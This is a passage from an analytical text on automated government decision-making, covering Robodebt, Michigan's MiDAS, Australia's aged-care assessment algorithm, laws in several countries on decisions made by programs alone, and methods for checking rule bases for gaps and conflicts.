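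Before 2016, Centrelink staff chose which mismatches to investigate and usually sought payslips or an employer's records before raising a debt. They sometimes averaged income too, mostly when they had no better evidence. Under the new scheme, Centrelink wrote to claimants and asked them to confirm or correct their income online. If claimants did not reply, or could not find payslips that were sometimes several years old, the program used averaged income. Centrelink had handled roughly 20,000 of these cases a year by hand, and at its busiest the new scheme sent about that many letters in a week.

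The government paused the automated matching in November 2019 and conceded in May 2020 that averaged income was not a legally sufficient basis for a debt. According to ZDNet, it first expected to refund about A$721 million on 470,000 debts, and later raised the number of debts to 507,000. When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, the judge said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.73 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. These figures for unlawful debts do not show how many people owed nothing, because the refunds did not depend on working out what each person actually owed.

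Undoing the scheme took months, partly because nobody had recorded how the program calculated each debt. Staff had to check the debts by hand to find those that relied on averaging, and ZDNet reports that collection continued on each debt until they reached it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, thought Centrelink's parent agency should have frozen them all. The agency replied that its software could not easily separate these debts from others that the same person owed. Forty years earlier, MYCIN had kept a record of the rules behind each conclusion. Even one extra field marked "averaged" would have let staff stop collecting the suspect debts within a day or so.

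A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the pilot, that debts calculated this way might be unlawful. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after Centrelink pursued them for debts. Holmes made 57 recommendations, but automated processes continued to cause trouble elsewhere in the benefits system. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments* reports that agencies unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments.

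The 2021 settlement had added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds. The claimants reopened the case after the commission uncovered new evidence about what officials had known, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

### MiDAS and the finding of fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began running the state's unemployment insurance in October 2013. Before then, staff at the Unemployment Insurance Agency investigated suspicious claims and decided whether the claimant had committed fraud. MiDAS could investigate claims and make fraud decisions without staff.

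One of MiDAS's rules resembled Robodebt's. Employers reported wages for each quarter, and MiDAS could spread them evenly across the weeks. Someone who worked through January, lost the job and claimed benefits from February would then appear to have been working while claiming.

Unlike Robodebt, MiDAS also assigned a cause when records disagreed. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used, and allowed ten days for a reply. If no reply came, it recorded fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, plus interest, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

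Fraud requires intent, which comparing wage records cannot establish. When a claimant didn't reply, MiDAS in effect treated the silence as an admission. This is the problem of the blank answer again, except that here the blank counted against the person. A claimant might not have replied because they were dishonest, or because they had moved house or found a job and had no reason to log in.

The agency stopped making fully automated findings in August 2015, after lawsuits and complaints. It then reviewed the fraud findings from the previous two years, and by 2017 it had these results:

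| How the agency had reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share of fraud findings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some involvement of staff | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, about 44,000 of the 62,784 findings were wrong, or 70%. The often-quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier count of 22,427 fully automated cases. Some people wrongly found to have committed fraud still owed money because they had been overpaid through an honest mistake, but the penalty depended on the finding of fraud.

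The error rate was about half as high in the cases staff handled, but their effect could have been larger or smaller than that. The table counts only cases that ended in a finding of fraud, so it omits any claimant whom staff cleared. Suppose 85 of every 100 suspicions were wrong before staff saw them, as in the automated cases, and staff never dropped a true case of fraud. To end up with 44% wrong, they must have cleared about 73 of the 85 innocent people. But the first assumption may be false, because nobody assigned cases to staff at random, and the ones they handled may have been better founded from the start.

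Even with staff involved, more than four in ten findings were wrong. "Some involvement" could mean much less than a fresh investigation. If an official sees only that the wages do not match and that the claimant has not replied, they have no more information than the program had.

The agency refunded about US$21 million. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, claimants argued that the state had taken their property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to respond. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in July 2022 that they could sue the state for damages, and the state settled for US$20 million that October, nine years after MiDAS started. Some claimants had gone bankrupt in the meantime.

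### The Integrated Assessment Tool

Support at Home, an Australian programme that began in November 2025, pays for care that lets older people stay out of nursing homes. It has eight levels of ongoing funding, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers into a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), which includes 11 established clinical tests. One algorithm then sets the funding level and another sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait.

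Under the previous programme, assessors recommended a level of care and an official with delegated authority approved it. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that the government decided to end this discretion while preparing its 2024–25 budget. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* dates the change to 1 November 2025, the day the new programme started.

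The instructions to assessors are in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers released under freedom of information law. An assessor who wants to recommend ongoing home support must accept the algorithm's level. They can still set the result aside to recommend a nursing home or a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care. They also help write the support plan, which has to fit the funding.

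#### How the algorithm reaches a level

The algorithm has three layers. The first covers what the person can do, the second how well their present arrangements meet their needs, and the third "compounding factors" that make their care more complicated than that of others with similar abilities. An official explained in an October 2025 email, among the papers of the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, that the Aged Care Rules, which are part of the law, set out the first two layers. The third consists of regression equations that are not in the Rules.

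A regression equation is a weighted sum whose weights come from data, so at least this part of the algorithm was not written by hand. On the source of that data, Hindustan Times reports that experts used people's assessment answers to score how much support they would need. Following people over time to see what care kept them well would have been better, but there is no public evidence that anyone did this. An algorithm fitted to experts' scores can at best reproduce their judgments, including any tendency to underrate a need.

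The IAT's classification algorithm is therefore best described as a hybrid of explicit rules and a learned component. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*, however, reports the department's statement that it is not aware of AI being used in the assessments. That statement is fair if "AI" means a chatbot, but it would be wrong to infer from it that officials wrote down every step and can identify the clause that gave someone level 2.

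In the same email, the official argued that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was not a black box. A year later, the Ombudsman said it would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. Both descriptions can be right, because regression equations are easy to read but only for people who have them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, and the Ombudsman welcomed this. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports, however, that he was not yet sure whether outsiders could use the information to reproduce people's results.

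#### What the department tested

The papers include prepared answers for organisations that employ assessors. One addresses how anyone will know that the algorithm is right once assessors can no longer use their clinical judgement. It begins with the more than 22,000 assessments the department used to build the algorithm.

Those assessments came from a three-month trial in 2023. Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, reviewed the data, and its report is among the papers of the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. The firm judged whether the data were good enough to build a classification that would at first run alongside funding decisions without determining them. It did not review the model itself, and it stated that whether the system could replace a human decision-maker was outside its remit. It also found that assessors had rarely completed the tests of memory and thinking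 in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. The review was sensible, but it addressed a narrower question and does not support removing the override.

Senators pressed the department on this in mid-2026. Rintoul reports that its secretary, Blair Comley, could not confirm that independent clinicians had validated the final algorithm, but he pointed to more than 200,000 assessments and argued that officials had checked each step of its development. Checking each step is useful, but small changes can still move many people from one level to another, and comparing the final results with clinicians' judgements would show whether that had happened. The Ombudsman later concluded that the trials and consultations had concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier law.

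#### Complaints and official findings

Senator David Pocock described a man with very poor sight who could find his way to the toilet because he knew his house. The algorithm classified him as mobile and continent and put him on level 2. He could not see whether things were dirty or which medicines he was taking, and Pocock believed any experienced clinician would have chosen level 4. Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) cites another case from the Ombudsman's report, in which a woman with a progressive neurological disease faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Her family complained about the priority algorithm, so a power to change funding levels would not have helped her.

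The department attributed poor results to the people entering the answers, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Data-entry errors probably did cause some of these results. But an assessor who sees an absurd level is well placed to catch such an error, and the department had told assessors to accept the level.

Ombudsman Iain Anderson published his report on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and he recommended changing the law so that officials can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. EconoTimes reports that the department had also failed to comply with two of the Robodebt commission's recommendations. One called for plain-language explanations, a route to review, and publication of the rules and algorithms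 behind automated decisions, and the other for a body to audit such decisions. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* adds that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications.

Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that he found many of the results inappropriate. That finding must rest on complaints and the other evidence he gathered, because he did not measure a sample. Anderson's report is strong evidence that the department could not show the system to be fair, but much weaker evidence of how many people have the wrong funding.

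A Senate committee went further in an interim report in November. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the committee called for immediate legislation to allow overrides and found that flawed scoring was causing severe delays in care. The government has so far preferred narrower remedies. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes one it has added, a way to edit answers after an assessment. The government has also added a procedure for assessors to refer difficult cases to the department. It expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms should report in the first half of that year.

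Editing answers is an awkward substitute for an override because it is suited only to correcting wrong answers. When every answer is true and the level is still too low, as may have happened to the man with poor sight, the assessor can raise the level only by entering something false. If assessors start doing that, the department will later refit its equations to data that includes false answers.

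### The argument from consistency

In its prepared answers, the department said the government removed the override to ensure that people with similar characteristics and needs receive the same funding. When assessors have discretion, two people in much the same condition can receive different packages because they live in different towns or because one assessor is more generous.

This argument is serious, and limited funding for aged care makes it stronger, because a generous decision for one person leaves less for those still waiting. An assessor sees the person being assessed but not the next one on the list, and probably finds it easier to override upwards than downwards. Families who know how to argue would get more from such an assessor than families who do not.

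The value of consistency depends on how accurate the consistent result is. Suppose a woman needs level 5, and the four assessors in her area would give her levels 3, 4, 6 and 7. They miss by one and a half levels on average. An algorithm that always gives level 4 misses by one, so she is better off with it, even though it is never right. If the assessors would instead give her 4, 5, 5 and 6, they miss by only half a level on average, and the algorithm is worse despite being consistent. According to Hindustan Times, one level is worth between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, so these errors matter.

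The government has published no measurement showing which of these situations Australia is in. Research on mechanical prediction gives some reason to expect a formula to beat unaided assessors, but those studies compared predictions with what later happened to people, and nobody seems to have done that for the IAT.

If assessors vary around the right level, some people get too much and others too little, but if the algorithm underrates the needs of people with poor sight, all of them get too little, wherever they live. Robodebt was consistent too, since everyone with Dana's record would have received the same bill.

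A fixed algorithm also does not make the whole process consistent, because assessors still choose the answers. One assessor may record that a man manages his medicines because he says so, while another may ask to see the pill box. The same calculation will then give two similar men different levels. Training and checking assessors would reduce that variation, so the failure to verify their qualifications is hard to reconcile with the government's own argument.

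The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing could also have limited inconsistency without banning overrides. The software already prompted assessors for a reason whenever they overrode a result, and the department planned to monitor how often each organisation did so. It intended to use these tools to stop overrides of funding levels, but it could have used them to permit overrides on stated grounds, compare offices and question any office that raised levels unusually often. This would have left more variation than a ban and cost money to run.

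### Separating the causes of harm

A wrong rule, a missing reviewer and a weak appeals process cause different kinds of harm and need different fixes, though people blamed "the algorithm" in all three cases.

| | The rule | Review before the decision took effect | Appeal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Wrong for people with uneven earnings | Removed for most cases | Claimants had to disprove the debt, often with old payslips |
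| MiDAS | Wrong about earnings, and unable to establish intent | Removed in some cases, weak in others | Many people learned of the finding after the 30-day limit |
| IAT | Error rate unknown | An assessor sees the person but cannot change the level | A request to the department within 28 days |

The harm to Dana began with the averaging rule, and human review would have prevented it only if reviewers had better evidence than the program. If Centrelink had kept Robodebt fully automatic but used her actual earnings for each fortnight, the program would have found no debt, even without a reviewer. If Centrelink had kept the averaging but required an officer to see a payslip or employer's record before sending a bill, the officer would have found that she earned nothing while on benefit and closed the case. An officer who saw only the average would have approved the debt. The 44% error rate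 in MiDAS cases that involved staff also suggests that human involvement alone does not reliably prevent errors.

Nobody yet knows how much harm the IAT's rule does. The harm from missing review is easier to identify, at least in single cases, because a trained assessor has met the applicant and noticed a fact that the algorithm does not weigh properly, but cannot act on it. Without changing the law, the department could test whether overrides would improve decisions overall. Assessors could record the level they would have chosen, with no effect on funding, and independent clinicians could then examine a random sample of applicants without seeing the assessor's or the algorithm's answer.

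Appeals correct far fewer wrong decisions than one might expect. If one in ten people with a wrong decision appeals, and the appeal body corrects four in five of those decisions, 92% of the errors stand. People who are ill or don't know how the decision was made are especially unlikely to appeal. In a guide for aged care users, Lauren Liao reports that requests for review of IAT decisions have risen nearly sixfold, and she mentions a Senate bill to restore human oversight. Hindustan Times puts the number of requests at about 800. We can't calculate an error rate from either figure, because many people with too little funding will never ask for a review.

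An appeal can also correct a decision without changing the rule. From 2017, a member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in several Robodebt cases that an average could not prove a debt. Centrelink accepted the rulings for those claimants and did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants could not cite them, and the averaging continued for more than two years.

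Older Australians who ask for a review of their funding level may face a related obstacle. The department says the Rules do not allow any ongoing level other than the algorithm's. A reviewer bound by the same Rules can correct a wrong answer about whether someone can walk to the toilet, but presumably cannot decide that a nearly blind man needs more help than the Rules allow. The route planned for January 2027 will help such people only if it includes the legal power to depart from the algorithm's result.

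## Legal limits on decisions made by rules alone

Legislation usually determines whether an official may depart from a program's result, as it does for Australia's aged-care assessors. Some legislatures restrict which kinds of decisions a program may make alone, while others allow automated decisions but give the affected person a right to human involvement. Few of these laws explicitly mention rule-based systems, and some cover a program like MYCIN but not one like Robodebt.

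### Germany and discretion

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to fully automate a decision only if another legal provision permits automation for that type of decision and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation". Officials have discretion when the law lets them choose between outcomes, such as warning a noisy bar or closing it. They have a margin of appreciation when they must judge whether a vague condition is met, such as a candidate being suitable for a post, and the courts review that judgement only in part.

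Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, give broadcasting-fee notices and vehicle registration as two of the few practical examples of decisions made by rules alone. Such decisions suit a rule-based system because the law has an if-then form, and the official has no choice once the conditions hold. But some decisions without discretion are impossible to program. For example, a statute may depend on whether there is a "prevailing public interest". In theory that question has one correct answer, which a court can check in full, but nobody can reduce it to a list of conditions. Some scholars would like section 35a to exclude these decisions too, though its legislative history does not support this.

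Learned systems gain little from section 35a. Where the law allows only one outcome, a network that gets 97% of cases right produces unlawful decisions in the other 3%, while a correctly written rule produces none. Learned systems are most attractive where an official has to weigh many facts, and section 35a mostly reserves those decisions for people. German law places few limits on programs that only recommend a decision. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials may then accept the recommendation uncritically and stop exercising the discretion the law gives them.

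The condition about discretion does not prevent factual errors. Robodebt calculated whether claimants had been overpaid, and MiDAS determined whether claimants had intended to deceive. Both were questions of fact that involved no discretion, so the condition would not have stopped either program. A legislature can also satisfy the condition by abolishing the discretion. Australia removed its aged-care assessors' choice of funding level, which made the decision easier to automate lawfully without making the right level easier to determine.

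Section 24 of the same German Act is more useful against factual errors. An authority that automates its decisions must still consider relevant facts that a person supplies, even if the automated procedure would not have detected them.

The tax code has a looser test than section 35a. Tax offices may automate an assessment unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. The case goes to an official if risk-management software flags it, a random check selects it, or the taxpayer requests it in a special field of the tax return. The taxpayer's request is especially useful because it can bring up an unusual case that no exclusion rule covers. Bavaria's digital law of 2022 drops the condition about discretion. Instead, authorities must regularly check their algorithms for appropriateness and objectivity and offer people non-digital advice and hearings.

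Scholars mostly consider a decision that violates section 35a unlawful but usually not void, so it stays in force and the affected person has to contest it. Automating a decision that requires discretion is a more serious defect and may make the decision void.

### France and self-revising algorithms

In May 2018 a group of French senators referred a new data protection law to the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), which reviews statutes before they take effect. The law widened the circumstances in which an agency could base an individual decision solely on an algorithm. *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld this, but on the understanding that the agency controls the algorithm and any changes to it. An agency therefore may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation.

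This control is meant to let the agency explain the decision. *Amendement n° CL237*, by the law's rapporteur (Forteza, 2018), specified that the agency must be able to tell the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the program handled their case. *France* (Lanna, 2026) lists this among the conditions for full automation, along with a ban on using "sensitive" data, such as data on health or religion.

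A hand-written rule base passes the test on self-revision because its rules change only when somebody edits them. Many learned systems can pass it too. A neural network frozen after training does not change during use, and an agency could validate each retrained version before releasing it. Explanation is the harder condition for a network, since a general account of its training would not show a particular claimant why they lost. Simple rules do not guarantee an explanation either. Centrelink's program did little more than division, but the agency would have struggled to meet the French condition because it could not readily identify which of its debts relied on averaging.

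Other French duties apply even when an official makes the final decision. A 2016 law requires agencies to tell people when they use an algorithm, explain on request how it affected the decision, and disclose its source code. According to the Défenseur des droits (2025), France's rights ombudsman, these duties cover algorithms that make or help make an individual decision, with or without personal data. This scope is sensible because agencies may describe a decision as "partly automated" when humans contribute little to it. Courts and researchers have questioned how substantial the human intervention is in such cases, according to a French report on Vie publique, the government's public information site.

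### What counts as a decision without a person

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right applies whether the program uses rules or a neural network. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

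Because the limits apply to decisions made "solely" by automated means, an organisation could try to avoid them by having someone click "approve". European courts have largely rejected this. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts by solely automated means, because staff involvement was little more than symbolic.

The EU's Court of Justice went further that December in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued in effect that it only produced a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that the score was an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it when refusing credit. Otherwise SCHUFA could have avoided Article 22 because it refused nobody, and the bank could have avoided it because one of its employees made the refusal.

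Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report the criticism that this ruling may leave applicants with less protection if they cannot prove that a person relied heavily on a score, which is harder to establish than whether any person took part. The criticism has some merit, since applicants rarely see how a bank uses a score. But a test of whether anyone took part would protect only people whose bank had not added a nominal reviewer. A regulator could also look for evidence of reliance by examining how often the bank's staff depart from the score.

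In a 2025 case about the Austrian branch of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice held that people can also ask which procedure and principles the company applied to their data. The company cannot answer by sending a complex formula. A rule base should make this duty easier to meet than a neural network would, provided the system keeps a record like MYCIN's.

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act generally allows solely automated decisions, which were previously restricted, subject to safeguards. An organisation must tell the person about a significant decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The earlier restriction still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful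 human involvement", which is close to the Dutch court's approach. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

The British change moves human review from before the decision to after it, and limits it to people who ask. A rejected loan applicant may lose a week as a result, but a claimant whose benefit stops is harmed immediately. Few people who receive wrong decisions are likely to appeal.

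Colorado also defined meaningful human review in its 2026 legislation on automated decisions. The MiDAS cases that involved staff suggest that a useful definition has to require more than a person's presence. It has to give the reviewer authority to change the result, evidence that the program did not have, and enough time to look at it.

### Which rule-based systems the EU regards as AI

The EU's AI Act applies only to "AI systems". Article 3 defines these as machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. They may adapt after deployment but do not have to. Whether the Act covers a rule-based system therefore depends mainly on whether the system infers in this sense.

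Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems based on rules that people alone have defined "to automatically execute operations", but includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" that draw inferences from encoded knowledge. MYCIN has features of both. People wrote all of its rules, but its inference engine chained them together to reach conclusions about a patient that nobody had written down.

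The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 resolve this by covering expert systems. One of their examples is an early medical expert system that encodes specialists' knowledge and draws conclusions from a patient's symptoms. The guidelines exclude basic data processing such as sorting a database, simple predictions such as using an average, and programs that rely on classical heuristics, such as a traditional chess program.

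By these examples, the four car rules are probably AI, at least when an inference engine chains them. Robodebt's averaging probably is not, because it only divided one number by 26 and compared the result with another. The aged-care tool would be harder to classify. Its regression weights came from data, which suggests it is AI, but its short weighted sum resembles the basic calculations the Commission wants to exclude. The classification depends on how a program reaches its result, which has little to do with how much harm a wrong result does.

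If a system is AI and the Act classifies its use as high-risk, Article 14 requires human oversight. Deciding whether people qualify for essential public benefits is one such use. The provider has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
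- stop the system safely.

The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An instruction to accept the program's result in every case, like the one Australia gave its aged-care assessors, would be very hard to reconcile with this requirement. But Article 14 mostly requires that people can intervene. It does not require a person to approve each decision, except under a stricter rule for biometric identification, and it sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch.

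These duties do not yet apply. The EU had planned to introduce most of them in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them shortly beforehand. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

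### American clinical software that doctors can check

The United States exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device if a clinician can check its reasoning. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse a medical image or a signal from a measuring instrument.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
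4. The professional can independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The agency expects developers to explain in plain language which patients the software is for, which inputs it needs, how its logic works and how they validated it. Software for urgent decisions generally does not qualify, because the clinician has no time for an independent review.

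The revision also relaxes the FDA's treatment of software that gives a single recommendation. The 2022 version classed such software as a device and expected exempt programs to offer a list of options. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. This matters for programs like the antibiotic adviser of Gárate and colleagues, which recommends one class of drug or abstains.

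MYCIN would have had a fairly good claim to the exemption, since a physician could trace any conclusion back with the WHY and HOW commands. But MYCIN did not give the reason for its tetracycline rule, and the FDA would have to decide whether the rule alone counts as the "basis" of the advice. Programs that read electrocardiograms fail the first condition because they analyse a signal, so they are devices even when their rules are readable.

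The statute does not restrict the exemption to rule-based systems, but it is harder to show a clinician the basis for a neural network's advice. The exemption thus rewards developers for writing rules that people can check. Its weakness is that it assumes clinicians who can check a recommendation will do so. The residents in Tsai and colleagues' experiment could check the tracing and still often repeated the program's mistakes. If regulators relied on evidence of that kind, they would ask developers to show that clinicians catch errors, which is much more expensive than publishing the logic.

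### Australia's disability law

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. A government bill introduced in May 2026 proposed letting the scheme's chief executive use computer programs to make "evaluative determinations". The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) defines these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Section 35a would forbid a German authority from automating most of them.

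The programs have less discretion than this definition suggests, because the chief executive must publish a decision tree, called a standard operating procedure instrument, for each evaluative determination. The tree lists circumstances that a computer can establish objectively and the outcome that must always follow from them. For instance, the program could approve an equipment claim if the item costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the person's plan. It would refer any other claim to a human.

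Some decisions require judgement only in form. The law forbids payment unless the chief executive is "satisfied" that a claim arrived in time. Being satisfied is technically a state of mind, but a computer can check the timing by comparing two dates. German lawyers recognise a similar borderline case, in which an authority's internal rules already determine how it will use its discretion.

Sending every unlisted case to a person is good design, as it is in any rule-based system. Requiring the circumstances to be objective is the weak point, because an objective fact can still be the wrong basis for a decision. Robodebt's income average was objective, and a computer could calculate it without error. A chief executive could have written it into such a decision tree, sincerely believing that an average proved a debt.

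In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) objected to the bill on behalf of the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). They knew of no other Australian law that expressly allowed computers to make discretionary decisions. In a separate statement, UTS (2026) warned that the bill would let a program decide a person's support needs and access to funding, and argued that the law itself should set the limits.

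Brennan and colleagues also objected that only the chief executive, who cannot delegate this power, can replace a program's decision with a better one. The department presents the restriction as a way to keep responsibility at the top. But the agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day, so if one in 10,000 went wrong, the chief executive would have 66 decisions to correct every day. People keep any right of review they would have had against a human decision, but they have to seek the review themselves. Another provision keeps automated decisions valid even if the chief executive failed to take reasonable steps to ensure they were lawful, though courts can still review them.

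In July the government agreed to publish the decision trees seven days before making them. It also promised an independent review of the whole law in 2029, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) summarises the Senate amendments of 18 August, which dealt with fraud, debts and eligibility but did not address automation.

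Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, and the Governor-General signed it the next day. NDIS (2026), the scheme's website, lists automation among the changes already in effect and states that people will continue to make discretionary decisions "such as on plans". This is current policy, but the law already lets programs apply the section on the contents of existing plans. The department says it wants this only for sorting supports into groups. The minister can add other sections through an instrument that Parliament can reject.

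### The attempt to restore judgement in aged care

While the government was extending automation in disability support, opposition and crossbench senators were trying to reverse it in aged care. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* describes a bill that would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believe the algorithm has underestimated a person's needs or priority. The bill would therefore have helped both the man with poor sight and the woman who faced a long wait. According to supporting documents quoted by The Weekly Source (2026), the tool would have "a supporting capacity only".

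If assessors could override results that were too low but not results that were too high, average funding would rise, and with a fixed budget other people would wait longer. That may be worth accepting, because too little care at home can put an older person in hospital, but allowing overrides in both directions would better address the government's argument about consistency.

The Senate had passed the bill by early July 2026, with the governing Labor Party voting against it. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, then promised his own oversight mechanism. The bill went to the House of Representatives, where Labor has a large majority. It had evidently not become law by November, when a Senate committee was still calling for legislation to allow overrides. In August the Senate also backed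 a Greens motion to abolish the tool, according to the party's press release *Labor humiliation* (2026), but such a motion cannot change the law.

### Does exempting simple rules leave harmful systems unregulated?

Critics of the EU's definition can point out that some of the most harmful government programs have been very simple. Brennan and colleagues list several Australian examples besides Robodebt. In one, the tax office sent up to 200,000 automated letters about old debts without explaining how the debts had arisen, and later apologised. In another, auditors estimated that the system for calculating pensions underpaid people by A$1.33 billion and overpaid them by A$3.67 billion over three years. An ordinary payment system can produce errors on this scale whether or not anyone calls it AI, although the totals don't separate errors caused by the program's rules from those caused by wrong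 information about pensioners.

Defenders of the exemption reply that a definition covering every fixed calculation would include payroll software and spreadsheets, so agencies would spend money documenting thousands of harmless programs and regulators would have less time for dangerous ones. But most of the AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk uses, which weakens this argument. Classifying a payroll spreadsheet as AI would not make it high-risk, though a program that accused benefit claimants of owing money might qualify.

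A better defence is that other laws cover simple programs. Here is how the European laws would probably treat a program identical to Robodebt:

| Law | Would it apply? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| German section 35a | Yes | A specific legal provision would have to permit automation |
| French rules | Yes | The agency would have to explain each debt, and could not decide an appeal on the algorithm alone |
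| GDPR Article 22 | Yes | Unlawful unless an exception applied, such as a law with suitable safeguards |
| UK Act of 2025 | Yes | Allowed, but claimants could demand human intervention and contest the debt |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | No duty of oversight under Article 14 |

Four of the five laws apply because of how the decision affects a person, however simple the program is. The exemption therefore leaves a limited gap in the EU. Claimants mostly lose the safeguards the AI Act requires before a system goes into use, such as testing it and designing it for oversight. Article 22 gives them a right to challenge an incorrect debt, but it would have been better to test the averaging rule on people with uneven earnings first.

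The objection is much stronger in countries without general rules on automated decisions. By 2024, Australian law had 46 provisions allowing computers to make decisions, many of them without safeguards, according to Brennan and colleagues. The Robodebt royal commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework. The government consulted on one in late 2024 but had published no proposal by the end of May 2026.

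## Testing rules and keeping them up to date

A law can give people the right to contest a program's decision, but the program's owner still needs other ways to find rules that are missing or out of date. Engineers can find some of these faults by examining the rule base before the program handles any cases. They usually learn about the rest from cases that have already gone wrong.

### Gaps, conflicts and loops

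The rules in a rule base can each look sensible but together miss some cases and give incompatible answers in others. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that searched for such faults in ONCOCIN, a system that proposed cancer treatment plans to doctors. The program grouped the rules by what they concluded, so all the rules for setting the dose of one drug went together. For each group, it listed every combination of the values in the rules' conditions and worked out which rules applied to each.

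A gap is a combination of conditions that no rule covers. Two rules conflict if they both apply to a case but reach incompatible conclusions. If two rules cover the same cases and reach the same conclusion, one of them is redundant. A rule that only repeats a more general rule with extra conditions is also redundant.

Suppose the garage decides what to do about a car that won't start from three facts: whether the battery warning light came on during the last drive (two values), how old the battery is (three ranges), and whether the headlights are dim or bright (two values). That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. The garage has four rules:

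- Rule A: if the warning light came on, send the car to a mechanic.
- Rule B: if the headlights are dim and the battery is more than five years old, recommend a new battery.
- Rule C: if the light stayed off, the headlights are dim and the battery is two to five years old, recharge the battery.
- Rule D: if the light stayed off and the headlights are bright, test the starter motor.

| Warning light | Headlights | Battery under 2 years | Battery 2 to 5 years | Battery over 5 years |
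|---|---|---|---|---|
| Came on | Dim | Mechanic (A) | Mechanic (A) | **Conflict:** mechanic (A), new battery (B) |
| Came on | Bright | Mechanic (A) | Mechanic (A) | Mechanic (A) |
| Stayed off | Dim | **Gap:** no rule | Recharge (C) | New battery (B) |
| Stayed off | Bright | Starter motor (D) | Starter motor (D) | Starter motor (D) |

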